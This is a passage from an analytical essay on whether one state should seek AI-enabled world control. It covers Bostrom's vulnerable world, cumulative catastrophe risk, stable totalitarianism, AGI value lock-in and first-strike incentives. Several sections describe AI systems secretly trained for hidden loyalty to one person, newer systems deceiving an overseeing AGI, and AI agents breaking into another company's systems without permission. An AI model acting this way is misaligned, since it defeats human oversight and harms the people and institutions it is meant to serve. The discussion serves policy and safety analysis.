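A singleton could change which traits succeed, for example by taxing the faster group. An individual state can do the same at home, but risks falling behind states that do not. A state that falls behind can still survive with a small economy if it can do unacceptable damage to anyone who tries to remove it. The example also assumes that the difference in growth lasts for centuries, but both groups might reach the limits of technology and resources long before then.

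### Weapons that small groups could use

All of these problems arise between organised powers, but a few individuals would also be a danger if they could do what only states can do now. Building an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any government that tried to keep the method secret would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have discovered it.

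Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most important coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

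A small proportion of dangerous people would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, and could not be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, at least eight cities would still be destroyed. If the weapon were a germ that could kill billions from a single release, the police would have to stop every one of them.

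To prevent such attacks, states would have to watch their own people extremely closely. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the system might have to be in place before anyone saw the danger, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

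Even if most countries put their populations under surveillance, a group in one country that refused to do so, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, could endanger everyone. Bostrom concludes that some vulnerabilities require global enforcement as well as domestic policing. Under his hypothesis, a superpower could provide this enforcement if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He makes no overall judgement about whether the protection would be worth the danger of giving anyone such powers.

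One reply is that the world could spread defences instead of controlling weapons. Supporters of this approach, often called d/acc (for defensive or decentralised acceleration), want to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Monitoring waste water can reveal an outbreak early, screening DNA orders can stop people buying the parts of a virus, and ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in the air. Defence has succeeded more completely in software. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps a program's parts isolated from one another, and systems built on it withstood hackers in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If defence were generally as strong as attack, well-behaved people and AI systems could contain the others, much as societies contain criminals today.

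Critics answer that an attacker needs only one weapon that the defenders cannot stop. Some technologies may be offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with them is much cheaper than defending against them. If a state spends hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors, an enemy can respond with more missiles or put a bomb in a shipping container. A health system that could handle one engineered pandemic might fail if someone released two at once. On this view, the authorities must control dangerous capabilities before they become cheap, because each fall in cost increases the number of people the authorities have to watch.

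The critics are right that success in software is weak evidence about biology, but they have not shown that a cheap weapon without any adequate defence exists, and governments can affect when one appears. Bostrom himself recommends slowing dangerous research relative to protective research, and gives laser enrichment of uranium as an example of research to discourage. Controlling such weapons also does not require the great powers to stop being rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while they had missiles pointed at each other. The United States and China could similarly share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI systems away from everyone else.

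Better domestic policing would also do little about wars between governments. Bostrom thinks it could even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

### How small yearly risks add up

A risk of catastrophe that looks tolerable in any one year may be intolerable over centuries. If the yearly risk is r, and it stays constant and is independent from year to year, the chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)^t. With an illustrative yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through 200 years is about 37 per cent.

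Long-run survival is much more likely if the danger fades. Suppose that the risk starts at 0.5 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, to 0.475 per cent in the second year and so on. These yearly risks add up to 0.005/0.05, or 0.1, even if they continue for ever. The chance of long-run survival is then about e to the power of −0.1, or 90 per cent.

| How the yearly risk changes from 0.5% | Survival after 50 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
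|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| It falls by 5% a year | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| It falls by 1% a year | 82% | 65% | 61% |
| It halves after 100 years, then falls to a third after 200 and a quarter after 300 | 82% | 58% | 30% |

In the last row, the risk falls every year, but the chance of survival still tends towards zero because the yearly risks add up without limit. For the world to have a lasting chance of survival, the risk must fall fast enough to keep that sum finite.

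We cannot tell from the historical record how high the yearly risk of nuclear war between great powers is. The world has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years without such a war. The chance of avoiding one for that long would be about 92 per cent with a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, 67 per cent with a risk of 0.5 per cent, and 20 per cent with a risk of 2 per cent. Our experience is some evidence against a yearly risk of 2 per cent, but it hardly distinguishes between the two lower risks.

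There is reason to expect the danger from a particular weapon to fall, because states learn to manage crises and defences sometimes catch up. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a destructive technology and closing when protection becomes affordable, but he adds that adequate protection against nuclear weapons may never be possible. Even if each vulnerability eventually closed, new ones might open just as often, leaving the total risk roughly constant.

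Moving into space might help, since a war on Earth would not necessarily reach people elsewhere. But an article in Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, argues that colonisation could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the same author's academic paper, calls this view "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments could delay human flourishing. Distance protects settlements from some weapons but makes agreements between them harder to enforce. It seems unsafe to rely on space settlement to reduce the total risk.

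A singleton would carry risks of its own, so what matters is how much it would reduce the overall risk. Suppose it cut a constant yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, but establishing it carried a 30 per cent chance of the same catastrophe. Continued rivalry would then give the better chance of survival for the first 89 years, and the singleton would afterwards. If the risk under rivalry instead fell by 5 per cent a year, rivalry would always give the better chance. The case for accepting a large danger now to end rivalry therefore depends on the danger of rivalry lasting a long time.

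### Whether rivalry can last

Some people think there is no real choice between control by one state and a multipolar world, because rivalry must end sooner or later. If it never ended, hostile powers would keep large armies and build ever more capable AI, perhaps while spreading into space, yet either none would ever gain a decisive lead, or several would and each would choose not to use it. That is possible but seems to require a lot of luck. It seems more likely that one side would win a war, or that the powers would agree on a shared system of enforcement that none of them could later resist.

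The calculation about yearly risks also applies to the chance that someone will take control of the world and keep it. If that chance stays the same each year, someone almost certainly will eventually. If it falls quickly enough, rivalry may last indefinitely. The argument that rivalry will end in permanent control therefore depends on opportunities for control continuing to arise. They may, because fast progress in AI could repeatedly upset the military balance. But several powers with similar AI might also copy one another's advances quickly enough to restore it.

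Rivalry could also end without one state controlling the world. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but a war between them is now almost unthinkable. France still has nuclear weapons and can refuse any German demand. If the United States and China became as friendly, the world would still be multipolar, but much of the danger would be gone.

In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons would unite the world. He expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had built up a considerable store of bombs. None of the three outcomes had occurred by 2000.

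Russell predicted a monopoly of the major weapons. Some readers have defended his forecast by citing American power in the 1990s, but Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads then.

UnHerd (2021), an online magazine, offers ten explanations for his failure, several of them jokes. The serious ones have different implications for the future. Mutually assured destruction made nuclear war unattractive because neither side could expect to win, but that protection will last only as long as retaliation remains possible. Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than people feared in 1950, and nine countries have them today. A country needs a whole arsenal and the means to deliver it, but this obstacle would not slow the spread of equally destructive weapons if AI made them cheap. UnHerd also suggests that countries avoid destroying their export markets, although extensive trade did not prevent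 war in 1914.

Technology may also explain why the nuclear balance lasted. Bombs became far more powerful after 1950, but nobody built a reliable defence against a large missile attack. Some people attribute this to unexpectedly slow progress in military technology, which AI might speed up. Others think the reason is that missiles are cheaper than interceptors, and add that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. If they are right, the balance depended partly on physical constraints and partly on a treaty, so faster research would not necessarily upset it.

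Russell's forecast may also have been reasonable and failed by chance. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 1.4 per cent from 1950 to 2000, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been about even. The failed forecast counts heavily against Russell's near-certainty, but it does not show that the period was safe.

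Russell's certainty that rivalry would end in disaster influenced the policies he supported. In an earlier article, he hoped that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe". According to Perkins (1994), he also hoped that the United States could use its nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviets with war, so that they would agree to world government or to international control of atomic energy. Someone this certain can justify taking enormous risks to end the rivalry, even though they may be wrong, as Russell was about the next fifty years.

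The historical evidence on whether the world will eventually come under a single authority, or singleton, is mixed. In 1648 the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states, by one count. The same territory now contains about seven, nearly all of them members of the European Union and NATO. Those who expect a singleton see this as part of the long growth of political units that Bostrom describes. Their opponents reply that the system of competing states has survived for more than three centuries, and suspect that a single authority seems inevitable mainly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine.

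Both sides can be right, because one counts all states and the other counts only the great powers. Hundreds of German states disappeared, but Europe still had several great powers in 1700, 1815 and 1914, and coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. However, a balance among the largest powers can also end with one absorbing all the others. The state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, ending a contest among Chinese states that had lasted for more than two centuries. Such a victory need not be permanent. Later dynasties fell, and China broke apart and reunited several times.

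### Which dangers need a singleton

States can control an arms race by agreeing about the weapon itself, while remaining rivals in everything else. Such an agreement is hardest to keep in wartime. The Spectator (1947) reported Russell's view that international inspection might prevent the manufacture of atomic bombs in peacetime, but that only a world government could prevent it during a war. His objection is strongest for weapons that a state could build quickly and use to win at once. If rebuilding takes years and other countries can see it happening, an agreement still gives them time to respond. An agreement on AI would therefore have to cover chips and data centres as well as research, since a state that kept the hardware could resume almost immediately.

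Weapons available to small groups require rules that apply in every country, but the rules need to cover only those weapons. The leading powers could write and enforce these rules together. The main obstacle is that each power would also have to accept inspection, and none could force another to comply.

To avoid extreme inequality, states would need to agree on a bargain before any of them has won, on terms the winner cannot later escape. They would need lasting leverage over one another, such as shared control of the most capable AI systems or the chip supply, because a written promise would not be enough. If one state controlled the world, the others would lose that leverage and depend on its goodwill.

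Competition in space comes closer to requiring a singleton. Countries could agree on property rights while everyone still lived in one solar system, but the agreement would have to bind descendants many light years away. Evolutionary pressure is even harder to control by agreement, because it could favour any trait that increased growth, and an agreement about one trait would not stop others from spreading. Both problems would do most of their harm over centuries or longer, which would leave time to set up an authority that other countries had helped to choose. They therefore give a government little reason to seize control of the world in the next decade.

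## How one government's rule and values could become permanent

A government that took control of the world could do great harm, but that harm could still be temporary if people were later able to replace the government. States already turn bad, but each one rules only part of humanity. The same family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite rich neighbours and hostile great powers, so rivalry between states does not reliably remove tyrants. But that rivalry has confined the family's rule to about 0.3 per cent of the world's people.

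### What corrects a bad state today

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage a bad state can do. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, as the Soviet Union did in its last decades. Other states may invade, as Vietnam did when it drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. People may leave. Nearly three million East Germans went west before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Foreign technology may reach a country whose rulers have stifled its own research. Better-run societies may also inspire reform or revolution. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, just before he began to open China's economy.

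A one-state singleton would be safe from all of these. It could stop any competitor from growing strong enough to overtake it, and no foreign army could intervene. Nobody could escape its rule by moving elsewhere. New ideas could come only from people it ruled, and it could suppress any idea that threatened it. People might still know of better societies from memory and history books, but the government could rewrite the books.

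An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also warns that a world government would worsen voter ignorance. This seems likely, since people judge their government partly by how other countries are doing. French voters can compare their hospitals with German ones, but voters under a world government would have no comparable government to judge it against.

One reply is that a singleton could preserve differences inside itself. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies and regions. Peru, for example, might set its own taxes and run its own schools, so that other regions could copy its successes and people could move there. This would help to correct a bad provincial government, but it would do much less about a bad central government, which could abolish the arrangement whenever Peru's example made it look bad.

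The loss of outside correction matters a great deal over long periods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decent government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance each year of giving way to a decent government. In the long run the country spends 1/(1 + 2), or a third, of its time under tyranny. If the chance of recovery falls to 0.01 per cent, the share rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99 per cent.

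A singleton might also be harder to corrupt, because it would have no foreign enemies for an ambitious politician to exploit. If both chances fell to a hundredth of their original values, the long-run share would again be a third. But an average tyranny would then last 5,000 years instead of 50, and an average decent government 10,000 instead of 100. Whichever kind of government came first would probably last about as long as recorded history, or longer.

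### How autocracies have ended from within

Without outside pressure, people would have to rely on whatever weakens a government from inside. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, could last indefinitely. In a 2005 summary of the chapter for the economics website Econlib, he notes that the main examples were short-lived. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan wonders whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or the world was lucky.

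*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that in Caplan's account, totalitarian regimes collapsed either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed the system. Only the second could threaten a world government, and Caplan thinks that even this depends partly on other countries. A totalitarian state that isolates its future leaders from the outside world risks falling behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn from abroad, they may lose faith in the system. A world government could isolate its future leaders safely because it would have no rivals to keep up with.

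Foreign influence may not be the whole explanation. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a post on Caplan's blog, a reader named John Alcorn asked why successors in totalitarian regimes had so often lost their nerve. Perhaps they were afraid of one another. Stalin had killed many of his own senior officials, and the survivors had good reason to want a less murderous system. They shot Stalin's former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in 1953, but when they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, they gave him a pension. A world government's officials might want the same protection from one another, even if they had never seen a freer country.

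AI could make succession unnecessary, as could a treatment that stopped ageing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto a computer, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But the copies might be less dependable than MacAskill suggests, because Stalin wanted power for himself and distrusted nearly everyone, and each copy presumably would too. A ruler would be safer with AI officials that wanted only to obey.

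Obedient AI would also protect a ruler from disloyal ministers and soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators have always needed many people to cooperate with them, and that AI able to replace those people would remove this restraint. Disobedience stops a ruler only when many people refuse at once. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed and the army cleared the square.

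Human soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd can each decide whether to obey, but copies of one AI system would probably all make the same decision. If an army were made up of these copies, the whole army might disobey a ruler if its developers had trained the system to refuse unlawful orders and nobody could retrain it. If they had trained it to obey him, there would be no human soldiers left to refuse.

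Ordinary people can put pressure on a government because it needs their work and their taxes. In 1980, strikes that began in Polish shipyards forced the communist government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union. A government whose machines did nearly all the work could ignore a strike. It could also use AI to read private messages and identify people organising a protest, then arrest them before it began.

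MacAskill expects most of the beings created after AGI to be AI systems whose preferences their makers can choose, and he thinks parents or governments may later be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population designed to approve of him, and eventually might not need to arrest anyone. People already alive could still oppose him, and with ordinary human lifespans they would take decades to die out. But they might soon be a small minority if he could manufacture loyal AI citizens.

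A ruler who felt this secure might have less reason to be cruel. MacAskill notes that a ruler doesn't need surveillance if the citizens are certain never to rebel. Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on Caplan's summary at Econlib, argued that a world federation would also deprive a would-be despot of an external enemy, a common excuse for seizing extra powers. Governments do often tighten their control in wartime, which lends this some support. But security has not always made rulers less cruel. According to MacAskill, Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938, after he had already defeated his main rivals in the party.

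Even a ruler who ended all repression could keep the power to resume it. His subjects would depend on his continued goodwill, perhaps for thousands of years. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might give up power or think carefully about his values, but he thinks such careful thought is less likely in someone who never has to hear an opposing view. He also thinks the sort of person who becomes a world dictator is unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

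### From control by a state to control by a few people

A democracy could win control of the world and then lose it to a few of its own citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help them:

- A head of state could order the government to build AI soldiers and officials that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could give them the same hidden loyalty, and the army might adopt them years later without noticing.
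- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons, while those who might stop the group had nothing comparable.

Elected presidents have tried to seize power without AI, and the armed forces have often decided the result. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Peru's Congress with the army's support, and he stayed in office until 2000. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, enough members had entered the building to hold a vote, and they voted unanimously against the decree. Yoon withdrew it before morning. The troops did not drag members out, though the special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to do so. Yoon denied giving the order. The Constitutional Court removed him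 from office in April 2025.

South Korea's defences all depended on people whom AI could replace. The legislature could meet because soldiers did not prevent it, and the court's ruling took effect because officials and police obeyed it. For checks like these to survive, AI systems in the army and the civil service would have to obey the law even when the leader who commanded them ordered otherwise. They would have to follow court rulings and stop taking orders from a president whose term had ended. Legislators would need to know what instructions the systems had received, and inspectors independent of the developer would need to test them for secret loyalties. Courts, legislators and opposition parties would also need capable AI of their own.

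The United States has most of the institutions this would require, but its president is also commander-in-chief. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, whereas an AI soldier built only to follow the chain of command would obey the president even in a dispute with Congress. China has fewer legal checks on its leader. Its army answers to the Communist Party, Xi Jinping chairs the party commission that controls it, and in 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi still depends on party officials and generals to carry out his decisions, but that restraint would weaken if machines did their work.

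Racing to win at AI could damage these checks before anyone planned a coup. A government that wanted to keep its lead would have reason to restrict knowledge of its best systems to a few people and to let them act without waiting for legislators or courts. It could defend this secrecy as protection against foreign spies. By the time it was ahead of every other country, a few officials might already control systems that nobody else in the government understood.

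In a multipolar world, if a coup took place in one country, other powers could shelter its opponents or at least confine the new rulers to their own country. If one state controlled the world, a coup there would give the new rulers control of the world. If that state were a democracy with a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to a group that could keep power permanently, it would have an even chance of falling within 69 years. An American or Chinese citizen who trusted the present government with the world would therefore also have to trust every later government, or be sure that none of them could escape the constitution's limits.

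### How an institution could last for millions of years

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his treatment of such lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy" and lacks an in-depth technical report. He could refer readers only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later worked on a fuller argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

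In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly. They think institutions run by AGI could very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument applies to almost any set of values, good or bad.

The easiest part is keeping a record that does not decay. Suppose that a trained AI system takes up 10 trillion bits and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing by accident in a year. A single copy would pick up about 10 million errors a year. If the owners kept three copies and once a year restored every bit to the value that most copies had, about 30 errors a year would get through. With eleven copies, an error would get through only if at least six copies failed at the same bit in the same year. The chance of that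 happening once in a billion years is about 1 in 200 billion.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A war or a solar storm could destroy several at once, so the owners would need to store them far apart. Distance would not help against a saboteur who altered all of them, or against a mistake in the original.

People may come to apply a law differently even if its text is perfectly preserved. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation on trains, and in 1954 different judges held that the same text forbade segregation in state schools. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore preserve an interpreter as well as a text. An AGI that understood what the founders wanted could be stored exactly, and the government could consult it whenever a dispute arose.

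MacAskill explains how a dominant power might use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The power would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then design all police and military AI to obey the constitution, to accept the AGI's judgement in unclear cases, and to stop anyone from building disloyal systems. It would also keep copies of the original AGI in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the power could reload a copy and ask it whether they still had the right aims. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means.

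Checking each generation of AI systems against the original prevents small changes in their aims from building up. Suppose each generation has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing on its aims correctly, but its makers compare it only with the generation before. After a thousand generations, the aims have about a 37 per cent chance of still being intact. If the makers compare every generation with the original, they can catch and correct a mistake before the next generation inherits it.

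For this to work, the founders must first give an AGI the aims they intend. If they fail, they may make the wrong aims permanent or lose control altogether. Testing could not fully reassure them, because they would need to know how the system would behave in circumstances that might not arise for a million years.

An unchanged interpreter would also become out of date. James Madison, for example, would need a lot explained to him before he could rule on a case about computer software. The original AGI would learn much faster, but its obvious source of information would be the newer systems it is supposed to check. Those systems could mislead it by describing a case in a way that led it to a particular answer. If it learned enough to judge for itself, its own aims might change. The founders could ask several copies the same question and give each one different information, which would make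 deception harder but not impossible.

The founders would also have to agree on what to preserve. A president, a general and the head of an AI company might all want permanence and still fight over whose instructions the system should follow. They might write a vague compromise, and an AGI that enforced it faithfully would leave many questions undecided. A single ruler would avoid this quarrel but might make the system obey his later wishes, and his changes of mind would then become the main source of change in the world.

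Finally, the institution must have no outside rival strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military power supports the institution when it begins. A one-state singleton would meet this condition on Earth, but it would also have to prevent its space colonies from becoming independent, and it might one day meet aliens. New inventions could also threaten its rule. MacAskill thinks this danger would fade as a civilisation approached technological maturity, the point at which it had discovered nearly everything it could. Nobody knows how far away that point is, so a government might first have to survive a long period of unexpected inventions.

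A government need not meet all of these demanding conditions at once. MacAskill imagines leaders who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years and who use that time to secure their rule for the next twenty, then for forty after that, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government could therefore pass the point of no return before anyone had built an AGI that could guard its laws.

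Whether leaders could rule forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls, as with the yearly risk of catastrophe under rivalry. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. After twenty periods, they would have a 36 per cent chance of having ruled without a break for more than 10 million years. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power. Past rulers have had to face new rivals, inventions and heirs, so their risk did not fall for long. MacAskill argues that AI might deal with all three.

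MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel in reply to those who think it is too changeable for one government's rule and values to become permanent. Nobody can predict where the ball will go while the wheel is spinning, but it always comes to rest. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that past change guarantees future change, but it gives no reason to think that history is more like a roulette wheel than like the weather, which never settles. His case that history could settle relies on the particular technologies he describes, most of which do not exist yet.

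### Rules that allow for change

Good governments might also want to make their values permanent. MacAskill points out that failing to do so could look reckless to people who feared that fascists would later take over. A democracy in control of the world might build an AGI to guarantee free elections and prevent coups forever. That would reduce the yearly risk of capture, but it might also make the moral mistakes of the time permanent. Madison, for example, owned slaves, and the Constitution he helped to write required free states to return people who escaped from slavery.

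Societies often abandon such views because new generations grow up without them. MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and he wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, longer lives could slow it, and so could parents who chose their children's moral views. He also expects people to be able to alter their own minds precisely. A believer could make himself permanently certain of his religion, whatever the evidence, and a party member could make her loyalty permanent to prove it sincere. A government could then demand the same of anyone who wanted a senior post.

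A singleton could instead make permanent a procedure for revising its values. The American founders did something like this when they included rules for amending the Constitution, and the country used those rules to abolish slavery in 1865, though only after a civil war. An AGI that faithfully enforced such rules would have to accept an amendment that its makers would have hated. MacAskill likewise says that a procedure for how values should change could last.

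If a world government could design most of the voters, or control everything they read, it could hold honest elections and still win every one. Rules for amendment would therefore have to protect citizens' independence as well as their votes. The government would have to accept this limit voluntarily, before it knew which of its policies later generations would reject.

### Rivals that lock in their own values

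Lock-in could happen without a single ruler of the world. MacAskill thinks that separate countries could each use AGI to preserve their own constitutions indefinitely if each kept a stable share of world power. This would be easier if defence were much cheaper than attack. In the past, new weapons have always ended periods when defence had the advantage, but he suggests that settlements around distant stars might be extremely hard to conquer. The first division of the stars could then last for ever, even if it only reflected who was rich or powerful when settlement began.

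Rivals could also lock in values by treaty. Two governments could build an AGI to enforce an agreement between them and design all their police and military systems to comply with it. Each would need to verify the actual goals of the other's systems. MacAskill thinks future methods for reading the inside of an AI system could make this possible. Such a treaty might prevent a ruinous war. It might also protect both governments from their own people, if each promised never to help the other's rebels.

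In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell imagined three oppressive superstates that fight constantly but cannot conquer one another. Their citizens have no better society to flee to or imitate. A multipolar world therefore protects people only if some of its states remain free and ideas or people can still cross borders.

Early lock-in would nevertheless be risky for a state with strong rivals. If it fixed its institutions while technology was still changing fast, it could end up with the wrong ones and fall behind, which is a version of the dilemma Caplan describes. It could make its ruler's position permanent and keep everything else flexible, but it would still have to let its scientists and officials learn from abroad. A state that already ruled the world could survive choosing the wrong institutions.

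Estimates of how likely permanent tyranny is are little more than informed guesses. In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan quotes his chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. The chapter also puts the chance at 25 per cent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and at 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. The lower figure is small almost by definition, because a world government can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are now. It also leaves out a world of separate tyrannies like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The 25 per cent figure is more informative, though it assumes only a world government of some kind, which could be a federation that countries joined freely.

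80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using a highly simplified calculation. It expects a regime that tried to make itself permanent to face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and other countries. If one state controlled the world, no other country could resist, so the risk in that case may be higher than the estimate. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, over how good the long-term future will be. He attributes most of that third to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, but gives no separate figure for tyranny.

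## The risks of trying to gain control

Even a government that would rule the world well and never become a tyranny could be wrong to seek control, because it would first have to get through a few very dangerous years. Rivals might attack before the attempt succeeded. The government might neglect safety to stay ahead of them, or lose control of the AI its plan depended on. China would face these risks as much as the United States would.

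### Why rivals might attack first

If the United States were two years away from AI that would let it dictate terms to China, and neither government wanted a war, the United States might promise to leave China a fair share of power and wealth. But China would know that nothing would force the United States to keep that promise once it had the AI. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that commitment problems like this one can cause wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

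An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose China's present position is worth 40 to its leaders, and Washington promises them 30 permanently. They see a 20 per cent chance that Washington will keep its word and expect nothing if it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. An attack on American data centres has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project and preserving China's 40, and otherwise ends in ruin, which is worth nothing. Attacking is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, so they attack, even though a promise they could trust would have been worth 30. Waiting would make sense only if they saw at least a 40 per cent chance that Washington would keep its word. If China were ahead, American leaders would face the same calculation.

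Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, but he accepts that this danger is real. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that the incentives for first strikes will initially be "tremendous". He expects each side to have only a short time to disable the other's computing clusters before someone gains a permanent lead, for example by building an impenetrable missile defence.

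*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which intelligence chiefs tell their country's leaders that within three months a rival will be able to disable the country's entire nuclear arsenal. Even if the leaders decided not to attack, the tension would make an accidental war more likely.

However, governments do not always react quickly. According to the post, the first foreign inspections of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme came two years after a defector disclosed it. A country with a lead in AI might similarly gain a few months by offering small concessions. But other nuclear powers that discovered the deception would have little reason to trust further promises, and less time to try anything short of force.

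### Less time for safety

Developers need time to check whether a new AI system does what they intend, and a close race gives them less. Aschenbrenner thinks a country might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. He therefore wants the democracies to have a lead of about two years, so that they can give up part of it when safety requires a delay. If the lead were only two months, he expects the United States would almost certainly keep racing.

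ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI companies are six or seven months behind American ones. A six-month American pause would use up nearly all of that lead if Chinese companies kept up their present pace, but the article argues that they would probably slow down too, because they make much of their progress by copying American companies. It estimates that without copying they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for six months of testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it.

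A country that only wanted to stay ahead could therefore be more cautious than the size of its lead suggests. A government that wanted to control the world would have less time for caution, because it would have to use part of its lead to design and build the means of disarming its rivals before they caught up.

A longer lead might not make the leader more cautious either. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a bigger lead was always better. Qian attributes this partly to anxiety, because people keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. If fear determines how large a lead the United States wants, it may want a larger one whenever it gets close to its target.

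### AI that its owners cannot control

To disarm another nuclear power, an AI system would have to break into protected networks, deceive skilled opponents and act faster than people could supervise it. A system that could do this to a foreign security service could probably do the same to the officials in charge of the system. Those officials could not rehearse the whole operation realistically without alerting the rival, so they might discover a serious fault only during the attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without permission.

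The government might also have ignored warnings to get that far. A scientist who reported signs of deception in the system would be asking leaders to give up their lead when they most feared losing it. If few people knew about the project, few outside it could support her.

### The case for seeking a lead

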